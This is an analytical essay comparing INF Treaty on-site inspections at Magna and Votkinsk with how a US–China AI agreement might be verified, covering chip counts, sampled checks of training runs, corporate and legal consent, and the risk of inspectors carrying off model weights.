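The hardware is large enough. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a recent generation, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would need nearly 1,400 racks, or about 140 truckloads at ten racks per truck.

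| | Pershing II first stage | Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 100,000 AI chips in racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.15 t | Under 1 g on a memory card | About 1,900 t |
| Easiest way out | One truck | A pocket or a network cable | About 140 trucks |
| Does the site still have it after it leaves? | No | Yes | No |

The team at Magna watched more vehicles than that every week, so a team of the same size could handle this traffic. Such teams have also been good at counting. Baker notes that inspectors under the INF Treaty and its successors mainly counted things and measured their length.

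The nearest precedent would be the American post at Votkinsk under START, where inspectors recorded the mark on every missile as it left. A team at a data centre would record chips going in as well as out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to check that declared chips stay in place. Each chip would need its own identifier. Inspectors could also compare the electricity the declared chips should use with what the site draws, and a large surplus would suggest hidden chips. They could check the power at the fence, but they would have to go inside for the first count because most of the hardware might already be there when they arrived.

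A chip count can be slightly wrong and still be useful, whereas one missed truck at Magna could have been a missed violation. If a rule only matters for sites with tens of thousands of chips, stealing ten in a van changes little, and moving 10,000 that way would take a thousand trips.

Inspectors who knew how many chips a site had would also know how long they had to react before it could break the agreement. Suppose the agreement banned any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations, and each chip managed 10¹⁵ a second in practice. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 116 days of continuous work to break the limit. Panda and McKeon similarly describe the main job of the International Atomic Energy Agency as detecting the diversion of nuclear material in time.

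But a count cannot show how the chips are being used. The August War on the Rocks article on an American–Chinese agreement compares the problem with biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. It places AI between the fermenter and the missile silo, which is large, fixed and easy to recognise. A data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but its chips can serve customers during the day and an intelligence agency at night.

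A limit based on computation also goes out of date. As engineers find more efficient methods, a training run that obeys the limit may produce a model that once required a run above it. The negotiators in 1987 did not have this problem, because the Pershing II's dimensions never changed.

Gate monitoring would also miss chips at other sites. A company that could not train a model at a monitored site might rent computing power in a third country, as Chinese firms already do. Renting a second production line for Pershing missiles would have been much harder. Counting chips at declared sites is the part of gate monitoring that transfers best to an AI agreement, but it would support a limit on hardware better than a limit on models.

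### What an inspector learns from outside the fence

Hercules made its rocket cases from composites, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* lists among the goods that Soviet intelligence services were collecting in the West. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*, written just after the signing, describes Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants whose adhesive-soled shoes picked up metal filings that gave useful data about the alloys. The fence at Magna kept inspectors off the plant floor, so they could not collect material this way.

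In Utah, the inspectors could learn enough from a motor's dimensions without learning its secrets. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) credits the INF inspections in general with this balance, and describes a hypothetical case in which governments inspect each other's data centres in the same way.

Whether that balance is possible in AI depends on the rule being checked. From outside a data centre, inspectors could see deliveries, building work and the power supply. That would be enough to check a limit on the number of chips at the site or a promise to announce new sites in advance, but not a ban on a certain kind of training.

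To check compliance, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would have inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, with physical access to the hardware and research projects and the power to question employees. Such inspectors would be hard to fool. The objection is that they would have to understand a research project to judge whether it is forbidden, and that understanding may be most of what a rival needs.

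Even a test result can be secret. *The GPT Dilemma* gives the example of a test showing that a model can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. A government would not want to share that result, even though revealing such dangers might be the purpose of the agreement.

### Checking a training run without entering

Engineers hope to replace the inspector's eyes with machines that answer one agreed question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, outlines a scheme with two parts: special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Such a scheme might work like this:

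1. Before training, the company gives the other side a digital fingerprint of its code and data. This is a short string of characters calculated from the files. Nobody can work back from it to the files, but any change to them would produce a different string.
2. During training, devices in the data centre record what the chips do and keep the recordings under seal.
3. The inspecting side picks some stretches of the recording at random.
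4. The jointly verified data centre repeats the calculations in those stretches, using the files that match the fingerprint.
5. The inspectors learn whether the results match, and nothing else.

Choosing stretches at random serves the same purpose as the eight canister openings a year at Votkinsk. If a company had faked 5 per cent of the stretches, checking 60 at random would find at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. A machine could make 60 checks far more easily than a crew could open 60 canisters.

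The scheme resembles CargoScan, which recorded two strips of a missile and left the rest blank. Like CargoScan, it requires both sides to trust the machine. Chips do not always get exactly the same result when they repeat a long calculation, so negotiators would have to agree how much difference to allow, and cheating within that margin might go undetected. American and Chinese officials would also worry about each other's devices in their data centres.

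The INF protocol, in the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, offers a modest precedent for shared control of equipment. Inspectors stored equipment at the airport in tamper-proof containers, in a room that neither side could enter without the other. This protected a tape measure or a camera well enough. A chip with billions of components is much harder to examine, and it could have left the factory with a hidden flaw.

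Estimates of how close such machines are vary widely. The Oxford researchers, who say they made pessimistic assumptions, think governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents a draft plan by Cankaya that would let adversaries check what happens in a data centre, but says many parts still need extensive work. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that AI tools could classify what chips are doing without leaking sensitive data, but says that judging the abilities of the most advanced models remains difficult.

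Governments could therefore send people inside now, which would expose many secrets, or wait for machines that would reveal less but do not yet exist. AI Frontiers can call a slowdown "ready" because the checks would rely on people. The team at Votkinsk also started work without its machine, but because of the fence, its members could do little harm during the 20 months they waited for it.

### Who could open an AI company

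The official history on the Federation of American Scientists' site calls the right to monitor a private industrial plant "extraordinary". Hercules probably accepted monitoring because the Air Force and the Navy were buying its motors. The leading AI companies earn most of their money from subscribers and businesses that use their models. They also sell to the government, but most could survive losing those sales.

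AI companies may need less persuading than Hercules did. Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes an open letter from AI company employees that is probably the same appeal. Who signed it matters because employees cannot commit their employers to anything. Supporting such tools is also not the same as agreeing to host a resident Chinese team, which no company has publicly offered to do.

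More parties would also have to consent. Hercules owned its plant, but AI companies often rent their computing power, so the owner of the building and the cloud company that runs it would have to agree. Other tenants may have data on machines in the same hall, and the AI company could not consent for them, just as Hercules could not waive the rights of visiting truck drivers.

The government could bind AI companies more firmly by contract. The Navy eventually repaid the company at Magna for its treaty work and added a fee, and the government could offer AI companies the same terms. The contract would need to run as long as the agreement and bind anyone who bought the company. The government could also build and own the data centre where both sides repeat the calculations. That would avoid much of the constitutional trouble, because foreign inspectors would be visiting government property.

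If a company refused both, Washington would need a law to compel it. No federal law obliges AI companies to report safety incidents even to the US government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Bills that would have required this stalled in Congress. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist and colleagues. Even if it passed, it would not give a foreign government any access.

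A law for resident inspectors would have to name the sites the inspectors could watch, oblige owners and landlords to cooperate, and provide for warrants when someone refused, as the law on chemical inspections does. It should also settle who pays if a secret gets out. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, so such a law would need votes from a party that does not control the White House.

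The government would need escorts too. The On-Site Inspection Agency had about 30 Americans at Magna to cover one plant. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Delo, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. If 30 escorts with technical training cost $200,000 each per year, one site would cost $6 million a year, or two-fifths of the centre's budget.

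Beijing would probably find it easier than Washington to open a company to foreign inspectors. Delo reports that the Chinese government has wide powers over technology firms and has already sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. The government's difficulty is finding expertise, because responsibility is spread over several agencies, some of which lack technical skills, and many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. The 1988 exchange survived a similar imbalance between the two governments' powers, but Washington had the advantage of placing large orders with Hercules.

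### What each side would hold

The obvious equivalent of the paired teams at Magna and Votkinsk would be a Chinese team at an American data centre and an American team at a Chinese one, under the same rules. A country that obstructed the team it hosted would risk the same treatment of its own team.

Chinese inspectors would have more to learn than American ones if the United States is ahead in AI, and Fist and colleagues recommend extending that lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. The same worry about an unequal exchange came up in 1988. An expert told the Los Angeles Times that the United States would lose more technology than it gained, while William Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought the overall value to the Americans would be at least as great. Both governments decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, so a rough balance was enough.

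Governments can also reduce the risk of inspections by choosing a site where the banned activity has already stopped, as the United States did when it offered the Utah plant. The closest AI equivalent would be a data centre that runs only published models and does no training. An American company could accept a foreign team outside such a site with little risk, and two teams like this might give both governments experience with the arrangement. But they would be about as unlikely to catch a violation as the Soviet team in Utah was.

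Retaliation would be harder to contain in an AI agreement between the United States and China. In 1988 the Americans and Soviets could exchange one telephone line for another, and the Soviets never seem to have used the team in Utah as leverage in a trade dispute, because the two countries traded little. The United States and China argue mostly about chips and tariffs, and analysts told CNA that Beijing is ready to answer new American restrictions in kind. Either government could easily target inspectors when looking for something to restrict.

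The exchange would also need a political commitment that neither side has shown so far. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to set up than two resident teams. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not operating by mid-November, and senior officials were contacting each other directly instead.

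### Immunity next to something that can be copied

The resident inspectors in Utah had most of the legal protections that diplomats have, so the Americans could respond to an abuse of those protections only by expelling an inspector or asking for consultations. Under the treaty, consultations were meant to establish whether an abuse had occurred and to prevent another.

These remedies suited a plant where the valuable objects weighed tonnes. At an AI company, an inspector who got hold of the model weights could send them home on a memory card with his letters, and his government could claim that the protocol's protection of "papers and correspondence" covered the card. Expelling him would not bring the file back, and the company might not know that he had it. Preventing a repeat would also help little, because the first copy would contain all the weights.

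An agreement could limit how much data inspectors can take out. The protocol had escorts check equipment as it entered the country. An AI agreement would also need checks on the way out, with no exception for papers carried from the site. It could require inspectors to use only instruments that the host had examined, leave all their own devices at the gate and take away only a short signed report, like the monthly reports from Magna. A typed page holds about 5,000 bytes, so a terabyte of weights would fill about 200 million pages, far too many to smuggle out in a ten-page report.

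An AI agreement could also limit the speed of the inspectors' line to their embassy, which would keep them from sending out large amounts of data without the host having to listen to their calls. The INF protocol guaranteed the inspectors telephone contact, and a good telephone line of that period carried about 64,000 bits a second. At that speed, sending one terabyte would take about four years.

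These limits would protect a model's weights but not the ideas used to train it. A better training method may be short enough for an inspector to memorise. Inspectors would therefore pose a greater risk in offices, among researchers, than at a data centre, where they would mostly meet technicians. The 50 km travel zone adds to the risk, since resident inspectors could also meet researchers outside working hours.

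Foreign governments can already try to steal models by breaking into a company's network or recruiting its staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that security good enough to stop the theft of chips may be easy to verify, but that the much higher level needed to protect weights may be harder. A company that cannot keep hackers out of its network has more to fear from them than from a few inspectors outside its fence. A resident inspector with a desk in the laboratory would pose a greater risk than inspectors outside the fence, because he could talk with the company's researchers for months, and the company could neither search his papers nor sue him.
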